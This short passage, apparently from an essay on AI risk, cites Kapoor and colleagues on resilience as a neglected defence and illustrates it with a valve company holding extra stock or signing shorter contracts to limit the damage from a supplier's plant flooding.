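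Kapoor and colleagues emphasise resilience more than most do, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. For the valve company, this could mean keeping three months of valves in stock or signing a one-year contract instead of a three-year one. Either would limit the damage from a flood at the supplier's only plant, even if nobody read page 14.
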